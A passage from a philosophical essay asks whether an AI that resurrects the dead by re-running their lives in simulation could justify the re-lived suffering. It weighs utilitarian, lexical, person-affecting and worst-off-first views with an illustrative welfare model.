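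The argument that re-running past pain adds nothing, because the past is as real as the present, would also excuse too much. If the future is equally real, a dentist could say that next week's toothache exists timelessly and that an anaesthetic would change nothing. But whether the patient feels that pain depends partly on what the dentist does. In the same way, there will be a re-run attack of neuralgia in the year 3000 only if somebody decides to run one.

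Someone who thinks instead that only the present exists has at least as much reason to object. On that view, Edith's pain no longer exists, and the AI would bring it back.

If the commenter were right that Edith is always suffering in 1886, the kind thing would be to give her a happier life without repeating the pain. The original pain would already exist, and the happier life could follow it. Running another attack would be useful only for working out what the first one had done to her mind.

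## Whether later happiness can make up for extreme suffering

If repeated pain counts, a re-run adds about another 550 hours of agony to the world, and whoever runs it has to hope that the second life makes up for it. Cannell thinks a long and joyful enough life would. People who want to compensate past sufferers rely on a similar idea, but they don't need later happiness to make up for the suffering. If an AI could recover Edith without a re-run, a thousand good years would be good for her even if they did nothing to make up for her illness. If the AI had to put her through the illness again, those years would also have to justify doing so.

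### Adding happiness and suffering together

Classical utilitarianism, the moral theory that goes back to Jeremy Bentham, puts happiness and suffering on one scale and adds them up. An hour of pleasure cancels an hour of equally intense pain, as do ten hours of pleasure a tenth as intense, and it doesn't matter who has the pleasure. On this view, a long enough happy second life must make up for Edith's nine years.

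The main argument for adding happiness and suffering together is that people already accept some discomfort for a larger pleasure, and seem to be better off for it. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, points out that they go to the gym, work hard to buy nicer food, and sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. If a larger pleasure can make up for a small pain, it would be strange for this to stop being true at some point as pains get worse.

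Adding up happiness and suffering requires a zero point, and it isn't obvious where to put it. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik (2015) imagines a simple learning program whose rewards run from 0 to 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 makes up for one of 0.3. If 1 is neutral, nearly everything the program gets is suffering. Humans have a better idea of what neutral feels like, but few could say how much pleasure makes up for a given pain.

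Adding up pleasure and pain seems least plausible when the pleasure is mild and lasts a very long time. Suppose an hour of torture is a million times as bad as an hour in a warm bath is good. A million hours is about 114 years, so if we simply add, a man should accept an hour of torture followed by 115 years in the bath. If the torture is a billion times as bad, the bath has to last about 114,000 years, but an endless bath would still be long enough. Many people would refuse however long the bath lasted, because no moment in it matters nearly as much as the torture.

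The claim that later happiness can make up for extreme suffering is harder to accept when the pleasure is spread over many people. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* describes a choice between two outcomes. In one, everybody has a century without pleasure or pain, followed by one tiny pain. In the other, one person has a century of torture, while everyone else has fifty years of tiny pains, fifty years of equally tiny pleasures, and two tiny pleasures at the end. If there are enough people, a classical utilitarian has to choose the outcome with the torture. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson answers that anyone who finds this absurd may be imagining the pleasures as too weak to match the pains. He may be right, but that doesn't make the torture more acceptable.

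Ord's better answer is that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about such large numbers. People find it hard to feel differently about a million people suffering than about a billion. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, contrasts this with failing to account for how intense suffering is. Someone who can't picture a million hours in a bath probably can't picture an hour of torture either, so it is hard to know in which direction the intuition is wrong.

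### Suffering that nothing outweighs

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, and "especially not one man's pain by another ...". According to Ord, Popper meant this only as a rule of thumb for public policy, but it led to *negative utilitarianism*, the family of views that give suffering more weight than happiness.

These views differ in strength. On the most extreme, only suffering counts. On a slightly milder one, happiness counts only when two outcomes contain equal suffering, so it would still be right to give up all the joys of a utopia to spare one inhabitant a prick from a rose thorn. On a weak version, suffering just counts for more than happiness by some fixed ratio, so Edith's second life would have to be longer to make up for the suffering. The *lexical view* matters most here. It holds that happiness can outweigh ordinary suffering, but that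 no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain severity. The name comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same.

Tomasik reached his version partly by thinking about necklacing, a form of killing in 1980s South Africa in which attackers put a petrol-filled tyre around someone and set it alight. Victims could take twenty minutes to die. Pain is usually stronger than pleasure in animals, probably because one bad event can end all of an animal's chances to reproduce, while the best event adds only a few. Tomasik doesn't claim that pain is inherently stronger, and a designed mind might have pleasures as intense as the worst pain. A benevolent AI might give Edith such pleasures, but Tomasik thinks relieving agony would still be more urgent than creating them.

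Ord's main criticism is that negative utilitarianism can make everyone worse off. Suppose each person would gladly accept five units of suffering for ten units of happiness, where the units measure effects on that person's own well-being. A theory that counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness would forbid the trade, even though it would make everyone better off. Ord adds that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) replies that Ord's essay makes strong claims without pointing readers to published work that challenges them.

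Tomasik answers the criticism more directly by letting the sufferer set the threshold. The test is whether a person would agree, at every moment of the pain, to go on for the sake of what comes later. Someone running for a bus to get to a play would agree, so the pleasure of the play can outweigh the discomfort. A man in a burning tyre would give up anything to make the pain stop, so nothing that comes later can outweigh it. The test still allows ordinary trade-offs, and it explains why the threshold falls where it does.

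In 1811 the novelist Fanny Burney had a breast removed without an anaesthetic. She agreed to the operation, screamed while the surgeon cut, and lived another 28 years. If at the worst moment she would have given up all those years to make him stop, then by Tomasik's test they could not make up for the pain. A lexical view could still approve of the operation, because the cancer might have hurt her even more. That reason would not justify re-running her pain to recreate her, because she is dead and no longer faces anything worse.

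The same test could be applied to a pleasure so intense that someone enjoying it would accept any amount of later suffering to make it last. This raises the question of why a person's refusal during agony should rule out a trade if a person's acceptance during such pleasure can't justify one. Tomasik admits that he has no argument on this point and sides with the person in agony because that is what he cares about.

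Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches a lexical conclusion without relying on anybody's reaction to torture scenes. The argument has four steps:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives come into existence, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living would make the result worse than adding nobody.
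3. If some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones, then so is a single tortured life. Otherwise one tortured life would be no worse than some number *k* of slightly bad lives, two would be no worse than 2*k*, and *m* would be no worse than *mk*, which contradicts the first step.
4. A single tortured life is therefore worse than however many slightly bad lives it would take to spoil the good ones. No number of good lives can make up for it.

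Mogensen doesn't say that we should accept this view. It seems to imply that it would be better if nobody else were ever born, because some future people will almost certainly have terrible lives. A defender could set the threshold so high that perhaps nobody will ever reach it, or could say that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine what we should do. The first defence doesn't much help a resurrector who wants to bring back everyone, because that includes whoever had the worst life in history.

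Mogensen's conclusion is about whole lives. If a murdered prisoner woke up to a thousand good years, the argument leaves open whether his whole life would still count as a tortured one. The argument applies much more clearly to a failed draft that the AI deletes, because that person's life ends with the pain.

### A sequence of slightly milder pains

The usual objection to lexical views is that pain comes in degrees. Ord imagines a long sequence of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. Enough of the milder pain always seems worse than the pain just above it. If there are a hundred steps, and two hours at each level are worse than one hour at the level above, then about 1.3 × 10³⁰ hours of pinpricks are worse than an hour of agony. If some amount of happiness can outweigh an hour of pinpricks, a vast but finite amount can outweigh the agony.

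Someone who holds a lexical view could insist on a sharp break at some threshold of pain. Gustafsson shows why this is hard to accept. In one outcome, everybody has a century of bliss, and then one person has the briefest and mildest pain above the threshold. In the other, everybody has a century of pain just below it. On the lexical view, the second outcome is better, however many people there are. Tomasik's test gives a reason for the break, since there is a point at which a person begs for the pain to stop. But that point depends on the person's stamina as well as on how bad the pain is, and it would be odd if the pain a stoical woman could bear mattered infinitely less than the slightly worse pain that made her beg.

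In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) uses a result by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz to deny that there has to be a break between neighbouring pains. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but that one or two seconds are not. In the sequence from a stubbed toe to one, two and then three seconds of torment, enough of each item is still worse than the next. For example, two lots of two seconds are worse than three. Ord's chain fails because those two lots add up to four seconds of torment, which are also worse than any number of stubbed toes.

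This reply is valid, but it rejects an assumption that Mogensen's third step relies on, namely that how bad a second of torment is does not depend on what else happens. On that assumption, if one second were no worse than *k* stubbed toes, three seconds would be no worse than 3*k*. So a defender of Vinding has to say that the third second is worse because of the two before it. That is easy to believe when one person's pain will not stop, but harder when three strangers suffer for a second each. Edith's attacks lasted a minute, which could well be long enough for the earlier seconds to make the later ones worse, although she had hours of relief between attacks.

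So the sequence doesn't refute every lexical view, but those that remain depend heavily on how long one person's pain lasts. An AI that interrupted Edith's attacks after a second or two might therefore stay below the threshold.

### Compensation within one life

People who reject weighing total pleasure against total suffering often object mainly to making one person suffer for another's happiness. Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering*, mentions Richard Ryder and Stevan Harnad, who think that pleasure can outweigh suffering within one life but not between lives. Vinding also gives the example of a man tortured in the Colosseum to entertain a crowd. If only the totals matter, a large enough crowd justifies the torture. Ryder and Harnad's view rules this out, however large the crowd, because none of the pleasure goes to the man.

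*The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote that a person used for others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". A patient who puts up with the dentist benefits from the treatment himself. The paper also gives the utilitarian reply that the people who benefit are separate persons too, each with only one life. Someone who demands a veto over every trade-off in which he loses may be assuming that other people don't matter.

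Unlike simple addition, this view does not let one person's happiness make up for another's suffering. An AI might be allowed to re-run Edith's illness for the sake of her own second life, but it would not be allowed to re-run Walter's despair to make the recreated Edith more accurate. The people in each failed draft would also count separately, so nothing that happened to the real Edith could make up for the suffering of a woman in a draft.

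A thought experiment from Tomasik illustrates both the appeal of the view that later happiness can make up for extreme suffering and the main difficulty with it. Pressing a button would create one person in torture and two in equally intense bliss. Tomasik would not press it and suspects that at least half of people would agree. He also suspects that more people would press it if it instead created one person who alternated between an hour of torture and two hours of bliss. He doesn't think the alternation helps, because the person wants not to exist during the hour of torture, and the bliss comes at other times, when nobody needs it.

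If Tomasik is right, happiness at one moment of a life can no more make up for suffering at another than one person's happiness can make up for someone else's suffering. That seems too strong, because it implies that a man can never compensate himself for anything. He clearly does when he agrees to a pain, bears it willingly and enjoys the result. In agony, however, he no longer agrees, and his only link to the person who enjoys the reward is that they are the same man. A view on which that link is enough gives no reason to object to the hour of torture followed by an endless bath.

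A very long second life also makes it less clear that the same person lives both lives. Turchin's AI improves the minds it revives, and after five hundred years Edith might have about as much in common with the bookbinder of 1893 as a stranger does. Suppose that good years compensate her only to the extent that she is still like the woman who suffered, and that this likeness halves every century. An endless good life would then compensate her only as much as about 144 good years (100/ln 2) in which she never changed. Cannell's argument that the pain is finite but the reward may be infinite would fail, because the compensation would be finite too. An AI could keep her more like her old self, but then she would also keep more of what the illness did to her.

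### Balancing off a horror and defeating it

The American philosopher and priest Marilyn McCord Adams thought that adding up goods and evils was the wrong way to think about the worst suffering. Her book *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999) is about *horrors*, evils that give a person reason to doubt whether their life could be a great good to them on the whole. She uses an idea from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm to distinguish balancing off a horror from defeating it. A later good *balances off* a horror if it is larger, and *defeats* it if both belong to a whole that the person can value with the horror in it.

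A climber's cold and exhausted hours on a mountain can be part of what makes reaching the top worthwhile. If she had been just as cold and exhausted while stuck in a broken lift, a holiday the following month might make up for it, but she would still be right to wish that the lift had worked.

Adams was a Christian and thought that life with God could easily balance off any horror. She argued that a good God would also defeat horrors, and would do so within the life of each person who suffered them. On her account, God suffered on the cross, so people in agony share an experience with God, even if they don't know it at the time. Once they understood this after death, they would not wish the agony away.

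If balancing off is possible, a resurrector could offer it by adding good years, but it can't offer Edith what Adams's God does. It could tell her that the second illness had a purpose, since it was how the AI brought her back, and she might come to see it as some women see a painful labour. But that would defeat only the second illness, and only if there was no gentler way to recover her. Her first illness had no such purpose, so she would have to give it meaning herself, perhaps through a friendship or a belief that came out of it. She would at least have time to try in a second life. The girl who died of burns at six would have much less to draw on. If an AI compensated either of them without a re-run, it would have to make up for only one illness or death, which it would not have caused.

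Ivan Karamazov, in Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), rejects both kinds of repair. He tells his brother Alyosha about a five-year-old girl whose parents tormented her and locked her in a freezing outhouse at night, and about a general who set his hounds on a serf boy in front of the boy's mother. Adams includes such child abuse among her examples of horrors. Ivan accepts that there may be a final harmony in which everyone understands why it all happened and the mother embraces the general. He says this harmony isn't worth the tears of one tortured child, and that he is returning his ticket to it. He then asks whether Alyosha would torture one small child to make all of humanity happy, and Alyosha says he would not.

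Ivan's prediction about himself is especially relevant to a second life. He thinks he might join in the praise if he were there at the end. He refuses now, while he still can, because he doesn't want to be won over. Adams takes it as a sign of success if victims eventually stop wishing their horrors away, but Ivan would be suspicious of that change of mind.

Ivan could refuse without holding a lexical view. Ord thinks that stories of a utopia built on the suffering of innocents get their force from the connection between the joy and the suffering, rather than from the amounts of each. Mogensen says much the same about Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a happy city that depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. He finds that his reaction changes if the child lives far away and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her. A re-run has that connection, since the AI causes the pain to get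 the result, so someone who thinks that happiness can outweigh any suffering could still share Ivan's refusal.

### What people say they would accept

Reducing Suffering's *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare* includes a question that resembles a resurrector's offer. In November 2015, Tomasik paid a hundred people recruited online a dollar each to take the survey, and 99 of them gave usable answers. In the question, a genie offers extra years of happy, youthful and interesting life after the end of one's normal life, in exchange for being burned in petrol flames for a minute first. Respondents chose how many years they would want, from under one to a trillion trillion trillion, or refused any number. Roughly 45 per cent refused any number, and most of the others wanted many years. Women were more reluctant than men.

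Tomasik himself points out faults in the question. Some people may have distrusted the genie or thought their burns would never heal. The very large numbers among the options could have influenced which answers seemed reasonable, and some people may not want a longer life at all. Even so, a resurrector could hardly assume that most people would take the deal.

The refusals matter, but so does how much happy life the other people wanted in return for a minute of burning. If one in twenty of Edith's attacks was as bad as burning, she had about 1,640 minutes of such pain. A second life of a thousand years would give her about seven months for each of those minutes, without counting her other attacks. In the survey, only people who chose the lowest option, a year or less, might have found that enough. The amount a person would want could also rise steeply after the first minute, so Edith might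 need far more than 1,640 times what she would ask for one minute.

People seem even less willing to trade when the pain and the pleasure go to different people. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study of 14 participants by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman. Pressing a button would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it. When the researchers asked how much pleasure would change their minds, the lowest answer was 800 minutes. In another version, ten different people would each have a minute of pleasure, and all but one participant said no number of people would be enough.

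These participants said what they themselves would do, and someone may refuse to hurt a stranger without thinking the result would be bad overall. Caviola and colleagues asked about overall value across nine experiments with 5,776 people. On average, participants thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall. So ordinary opinion gives suffering extra weight, but the finding doesn't show that most people hold a lexical view.

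### Who is in a position to judge

Most of the people in these studies have presumably never been on fire. Asking survivors would be better, but there is little direct evidence of what they would say. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* lists as an open research question whether any amount of good life would persuade a torture victim to relive the torture.

A survivor can be happy later and still believe that the suffering was not worth it. Tomasik cites Dax Cowart, a Texan who was burned over most of his body in a gas explosion in 1973. Cowart begged his doctors to let him die, but they treated him against his will. He later became a lawyer, married, and said he enjoyed his life. He still maintained that the treatment had not been worth the pain and that the doctors should have listened to him. If the revived Edith told the AI that she was happy, it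 still would not know whether she thought her suffering had been worth it.

A person in agony knows exactly how bad it is, but may be unable to give weight to anything else. Similarly, someone with an addiction knows how strong the craving is but is a poor judge of whether to give in to it. A person whose agony ended long ago can consider her whole life, but she may have forgotten how bad the agony was. Tomasik, for example, says he can't recall how awful his own worst experiences felt. Someone who has never suffered badly may be calm about extreme suffering simply because she doesn't know what it is like.

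Tomasik concludes that there is no impartial point from which to judge these trades, and he takes the side of the person being tortured. He says this is a choice, and siding with the survivor would be one too. A resurrector might do better to look for people whose answer doesn't change. Cowart refused while he was in pain and refused again when he was well, so neither answer had to be overruled in favor of the other. A woman who would agree beforehand, during the worst of the suffering and afterwards would be an equally clear case for going ahead. An AI that paused the re-run in 1883 could ask Edith whether she agreed beforehand, but it could learn her answers during and after the illness only by putting her through it.

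## The welfare of each option compared

A resurrector cannot collect all of Edith's answers without hurting her, so it has to decide by comparing what each option would probably do. An AI has five main options. It could leave the dead alone. It could re-run their lives in full and give them second lives. It could do the same with the worst pain removed, which is a gentler re-run. It could rebuild people from records without re-running anything. Or it could use the same computing power to create new happy people instead of bringing back the dead.

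### How many people died, and how young

The usual estimate of how many people have ever been born is about 117 billion, from *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* by the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), an American demographic research organisation. About 8 billion of those people were alive in 2022, which leaves 109 billion dead. Most of this is educated guesswork, because no demographic data exist for more than 99 per cent of the human past. PRB starts with two people in 190,000 BC, assumes steady growth between a few benchmark populations, and sets the birth rate at 80 per 1,000 people a year until 1 AD. PRB says the result may be somewhat low, while Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* argues that it is far too low.

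On PRB's assumptions, about 18 billion people had been born by 3000 BC, when writing appeared, and about 104.5 billion by 1900. An AI that started its simulation around 1900, when records become dense, would therefore leave out nearly nine in ten of the people ever born.

A great many of the dead were children. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) compiles evidence from places as far apart as ancient Peru, Iron Age Mallorca and eighteenth-century Bavaria. In nearly all of them, about half of children died before they were 15, and about 27 per cent died in their first year. Slow population growth also points to high child mortality. Couples had many more than four children on average, yet populations hardly grew, so a large share of those children must have died before having any of their own. Applied to the 102 billion people born before 1850, these rates give an estimate of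 51 billion who died as children, 27 billion of them in their first year. The real numbers are probably higher, because parishes often failed to record infant deaths and small bones decay quickly.

### What a re-run recovers of a baby

Suppose Edith had a brother, Samuel, who died of a fever in 1845 when he was five weeks old. He had no trade, friends or religious beliefs. A re-run would recover his genes, the brain he was born with, and five weeks of feeding and crying that he would never have remembered even if he had lived.

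An AI that had Samuel's DNA could grow a child with the same genes without any re-run. That child might be more like his identical twin than like Samuel himself, because genes determine only part of how a brain is wired. Sandberg's *How many persons can there be* (2012) points out that the rest comes from a partly random process in the womb, and that babies already differ in personality. A re-run has the same problem, because those chance events left no trace and the AI would have to invent them either way. The re-run would add only the five weeks, including the fever.

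Samuel died as a baby, so most of what he did in his second life, including learning to walk and talk, would be new to him. If identity depends on memory, almost nothing would connect the child who grew up in that life with the baby who died. His mother might still want him back very much, and a baby with his face and DNA might be all she could ask for, even though she couldn't tell him from an identical twin.

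His death matters for recreating other people's lives accurately, because his mother grieved for him and Edith may have grown up in a sadder house. But an unconscious figure could imitate a five-week-old baby far more easily than a brother who writes letters, so an AI could replace 27 billion babies with such figures and lose very little. The argument weakens as children get older, because a girl of six has a character and memories. However, an AI could save her mind before the events that killed her.

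### Animals

Turchin's chain of relatives, each asking for their own dead, ends with everybody who ever lived "and maybe even animals". Including animals would make the project far larger. According to Live Science, about 130 billion wild and domestic mammals besides humans are alive today, more than all the people ever born, along with 3.5 trillion fish. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimate that the soil holds about 10¹⁹ small creatures, mostly mites and springtails. That is some 85 million for each person in history, counting only the creatures alive now.

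Counting animals may exaggerate what is at stake, since a springtail may feel nothing. An alternative is to count neuron-years, the number of neurons multiplied by how long they were alive. *How many neurons are there?* estimates that the history of life contains between 10³² and 10³³ neuron-years, give or take a factor of ten. If people have lived twenty years on average, with 82 billion neurons each, all human lives add up to about 2 × 10²³ neuron-years, roughly one part in 500 million of the total, or less. Neuron counts are a poor measure of suffering, but they would have to understate the human share by an enormous factor for human pain to make up most of the total.

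The case for bringing animals back is also weaker. A cod left no records and had no wish to live again, and it is hard to say what a revived cod would have that a new, healthy one would lack. Even an AI that recovered only people would have to decide how to handle the animals around them. Edith bound books in calfskin, so her workshop needs leather, but the AI could supply it without simulating a calf that feels anything.

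### How many drafts

The comparison depends heavily on how many re-runs each person would need, which nobody knows. Turchin estimates that if gigabytes of data about the dead are missing, filling the gaps at random would take about 10^(10⁹) random minds, spread across many universes. Each civilisation would simulate a life only once, because others elsewhere would cover the remaining possibilities. An AI that could not rely on other civilisations would have to make those attempts itself. The guess on the Effective Altruism Forum, which its author called completely made up, is that someone with a large digital footprint would need between a thousand and a million copies.

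The Forum guess assumes that DNA, records and general knowledge of human beings settle everything important about a person except the answers to ten or twenty yes-or-no questions. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates settles about ten such questions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and choosing the best of a million settles about twenty. The assumption is optimistic even for a sketch of someone's personality. Sandberg calculates that the five traits psychologists use most, each measured to within 1 per cent, allow ten billion combinations, and picking out one of them would take about 33 questions.

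For whole brains the gap is much wider. Sandberg assumes that two brains with 90 per cent of the same connections belong to the same person. That still leaves about 10 raised to the power 6 × 10¹⁵ distinguishable brains, and picking one of them takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ bits of information. Someone who revealed 10,000 useful bits a second would need some 63,000 years to reveal that much. Written English carries about one bit per character, so Edith's four letters would supply 8,000 bits if each ran to 2,000 characters. Her DNA might add 160 million, but the total would still be less than a hundred-millionth of what is needed.

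Cannell replied in the comments under *Resurrection through simulation* that Sandberg was considering only highly exact recreations, and that success requires much less. He may be right, since much of the brain's wiring could vary without changing who a person is. But his reply is about identity, and it makes the number of drafts depend on how close a match the AI requires. An AI that accepts the first woman who writes the right four letters may need few drafts, but it is less likely to have found Edith. It could insist on a closer match, but it has nothing beyond the letters to compare her with.

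Simulating everyone together makes it harder to keep the number of runs down. Suppose each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of coming out right in any run of history. The AI could take Edith from one run and her neighbour from another, but after 1,000 runs it would have found only about 63 per cent of the dead, and it would need about 25,000 to find nearly all of them. Each run would include the deaths of some 50 billion children unless the AI used stand-ins. People saved from different runs would also remember slightly different versions of their neighbours.

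### A simple model

A little algebra helps to keep these quantities apart. Let

- *c* be the chance that simulated people are conscious
- *p* be the chance that the revived person is the one who died
- *S* be the amount by which the bad in one re-run exceeds the good
- *k* be the number of re-runs needed, including the successful one
- *G* be the good of the second life
- *B* be any extra worth in that life going to a past sufferer
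- *H* be the good of the new lives that the same resources could support

If the AI deletes the failed drafts, the expected value of a full re-run is

*c*(*G* + *pB* − *kS*),

while new people are worth *cH* and leaving the dead alone is worth nothing either way.

Doubt about identity reduces only *B*. If the woman who wakes up is not Edith, she has still suffered neuralgia and still enjoys her second life, so the pain and *G* are unchanged.

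Doubt about whether simulated people are conscious scales the value of the re-run and the value of new people by the same factor, so it cannot change which is larger or turn a bad re-run into a good one. Someone who thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that simulated people feel anything should care less about the whole question, but should rank these options in the same order as someone who is certain.

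### An example

In this example, welfare is measured in good years. The numbers are invented, and only their pattern matters. The second life is worth 10,000 good years, while new people would get 12,000 from the same resources because they need no rehabilitation. There is an even chance that the revived woman is Edith. *S* is 50, and Edith had 42 good years before she fell ill, so her nine years of neuralgia were bad enough to cancel 92 good ones.

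If one re-run is enough, it is worth 9,950 plus half of *B*, which is better than leaving Edith dead even if *B* is zero. For it to be better than creating new people, *B* has to exceed 4,100, so the second life going to Edith in particular must matter about two-fifths as much as anyone having it at all. Many people would accept that for their own grandmother. If the chance that she is Edith falls from a half to a tenth, *B* has to exceed 20,500, or twice the value of the second life itself.

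With a thousand re-runs, the pain comes to 50,000, far more than the second life is worth. *B* then has to exceed 80,000 for the project to be better than doing nothing, and 104,000 for it to be better than creating new people. With a million re-runs, both thresholds are about 100 million. If *B* is zero, the re-run stops being worthwhile after 200 attempts.

The two methods that involve less pain fit into the same model. Suppose a gentler re-run halves the badness of the illness from 92 to 46, which reduces *S* to 4, but also lowers *p* slightly to 0.45. Suppose rebuilding Edith from her letters and DNA causes no pain but has only a one in ten chance of producing her. The best option then depends on *B* and *k* as follows.

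| Re-runs needed | Best option as *B* rises |
|---|---|
| 1 | New people up to 4,100, then the full re-run |
| 1,000 | New people up to about 13,300, then the gentler re-run up to 920,000, then the full re-run |
| 1,000,000 | New people up to 20,000, then rebuilding up to about 11.4 million, then the gentler re-run up to 920 million, then the full re-run |

The first row is rather disturbing because putting Edith through everything scores highest if one re-run is enough and it matters a good deal that she is the one who comes back. A five-point loss in the chance of getting her back lowers the total more than the pain does. Gentler methods score highest only when drafts multiply the pain. This is partly because the comparison sets 50 bad years against 10,000 good ones, a kind of trade that many people reject.

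The sum also has an odd consequence for people whose lives were good. A contented farmer's re-run has a negative *S*, so each failed attempt to recreate him adds to the total, and an AI guided only by that total would have no reason to get him right the first time.

### Giving every draft a second life

Deleting a thousand women who have just had neuralgia is hard to defend, so suppose the AI gives each of them a second life. The pain no longer outweighs the benefit, because every woman who suffers gets her own 10,000 years. The total is *k*(*G* − *S*) + *pB*. With a thousand re-runs and *B* at zero, the total is 9.95 million good years, far better than doing nothing.

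But the project now uses a thousand times the resources, which could instead give new people 12 million good years. To make up the difference, *B* has to exceed 4.1 million, compared with 104,000 when the AI deleted the drafts. If a million re-runs are needed, *B* has to exceed 4.1 billion. At least 999 of every thousand people the AI wakes are new, and each began life with a disease that the AI gave her. The project is now mainly a way of creating new people, and it is worse than creating them directly.

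Deleting the drafts seems to sacrifice less partly because the figure of 104,000 leaves out the computing used to run them. A thousand re-runs of a fifty-one-year life take 51,000 simulated years, five times as long as the second life. If that computing could also go to new people, *H* would rise to about 73,000, and *B* would have to exceed about 226,000.

### How likely simulated people are to be conscious

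Although *c* cancels out of the ranking, it matters to anyone deciding whether to run simulations at all. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, mostly researchers on AI, philosophy and digital minds, in February and March 2025. Their median estimate of the probability that a computer system could in principle have experiences was 90 per cent. For brain simulations, the median was 88 per cent and the mean 81. Supporters argued, among other things, that a brain's parts could be replaced gradually with artificial ones without changing how it works, and that experience would be unlikely to vanish along the way. Doubters thought that consciousness might need living tissue, or that running the right computation is not enough.

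The value of *c* for a real project is probably lower than 88 per cent, though it is hard to say by how much. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample is likely to contain too many people who take digital minds seriously. Their question was also about what is possible in principle, and a particular resurrector's computer could fail to produce experience even if a better one would succeed.

The cancelling also depends on the new people running on the same sort of machine as Edith. The survey's median for machine-learning systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, was only 70 per cent. If the new people were such systems, their 12,000 good years would be worth 8,400 after allowing for the doubt. A single re-run of Edith's brain would be worth more, about 8,760, even if *B* were zero. An AI could avoid this by making its new people brain simulations too. If the same resources could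 instead support 12,000 good years for people of flesh and blood, whose consciousness nobody would doubt, *B* would have to exceed about 7,400 instead of 4,100.

The participants reached no consensus on whether digital minds would have positive welfare overall, and some worried that designers would neglect their welfare. A resurrector who promises 10,000 good years is assuming that civilisation will keep that promise for the whole period.

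### How the ranking changes with the moral view

In the sum so far, enough happiness can outweigh any pain, and anyone can choose the value of *B*. Different moral views give *B* different values, and some reject the sum. The table uses the same invented numbers and ranks the options from best to worst. "Gentler" means the re-run with the worst pain removed, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| View | One re-run is enough | A thousand re-runs, failed drafts deleted |
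|---|---|---|
| Additive | New people, rebuild, gentler, full re-run, leave alone | New people, rebuild, gentler, leave alone, full re-run |
| Lexical | New people, rebuild, gentler, leave alone, full re-run | The same |
| Person-affecting | Full re-run, gentler, rebuild, leave alone = new people | Rebuild, gentler, leave alone = new people, full re-run |
| Worst-off-first | Full re-run, gentler, rebuild, leave alone = new people | Rebuild, leave alone = new people, gentler, full re-run |

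On the *additive* view, only the total matters and *B* is zero. Creating new people always ranks first, so only second place is in question. Someone who holds this view can resist that ranking only by doubting that *H* is larger than *G*. A commenter under *Resurrection through simulation* who wants to revive the dead would rather create a child who spends a hard, solitary life studying nature than one who lies in passive bliss. If all the new people lived in passive bliss, someone with that preference would value their years less than Edith's.

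On the *lexical* view, happiness cannot outweigh pain beyond a certain severity, so a full re-run ranks last however long the second life is. The gentler re-run keeps its rank only if the AI removes every moment above that threshold. If the AI misses even one attack, the gentler re-run ranks below leaving the dead alone. Creating new people ranks first only if the AI can guarantee that none of them ever suffers that badly. If it can't, leaving the dead alone may be the best option. Somebody who counts only suffering would see no reason to create happy people at all.

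*Person-affecting* views hold that an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody. A common version gives no credit for creating a happy person, who would have lost nothing by never existing, but does count it as bad to create a miserable one. New people are then worth nothing, and Edith's second life counts only if she is really Edith. Each failed draft that the AI deletes is a miserable person it created, so the full re-run is worth

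*p*(*G* − *S*) − (*k* − 1)*S*.

On the person-affecting view, welfare with one re-run is 4,975, compared with about 4,500 for the gentler version and 1,000 for rebuilding. With a thousand re-runs, it is about −45,000. It becomes negative after 100 re-runs, so a person-affecting resurrector has less room for mistakes than an additive one, who can do up to 200.

The same commenter defends a similar view with the example of a woman who can have either one healthy child or unhealthy triplets. Adding up happiness seems to favour the triplets as long as their lives contain more of it in total. The commenter expects most people to think the triplets a worse choice than even one unhealthy child, and concludes that more people are not automatically better. On this view, creating people from scratch would be "far, far worse" than reviving the dead, even if reviving them involved some suffering. This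 argument may be persuasive for one re-run of Edith, but it is much less so for a thousand drafts, because each draft is itself a person created from scratch and made to suffer.

A *worst-off-first* view gives extra weight to benefits and harms that fall on people whose lives have gone badly. Creating new people helps no one who is badly off, provided that those who never exist are not counted as badly off. With a single re-run, the ranking matches the person-affecting one, since the most faithful method has the best chance of helping Edith. With a thousand re-runs, the deleted drafts are among the worst off. Most of Edith's 10,000 years, by contrast, would come when her life was already going well, so they count for less. If they count for even 12 per cent less, the gentler re-run loses its small gain and ranks below leaving her dead.

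If every draft gets a second life and there are resources for everybody, the options return to their order in the first column on all three views other than the lexical one. The second lives make no difference on the lexical view, because a thousand women have still been through agony that, on that view, nothing can outweigh.

Where rebuilding ranks depends heavily on the guess that it has only a one in ten chance of producing Edith. A re-run beats it on the original sum only if the improvement in that chance, multiplied by *B*, is greater than *kS*. With a thousand re-runs and the numbers above, *B* has to exceed 125,000. If the two methods were equally likely to produce her, the re-run would be worse on every view, because it would add pain without improving the chance of success.

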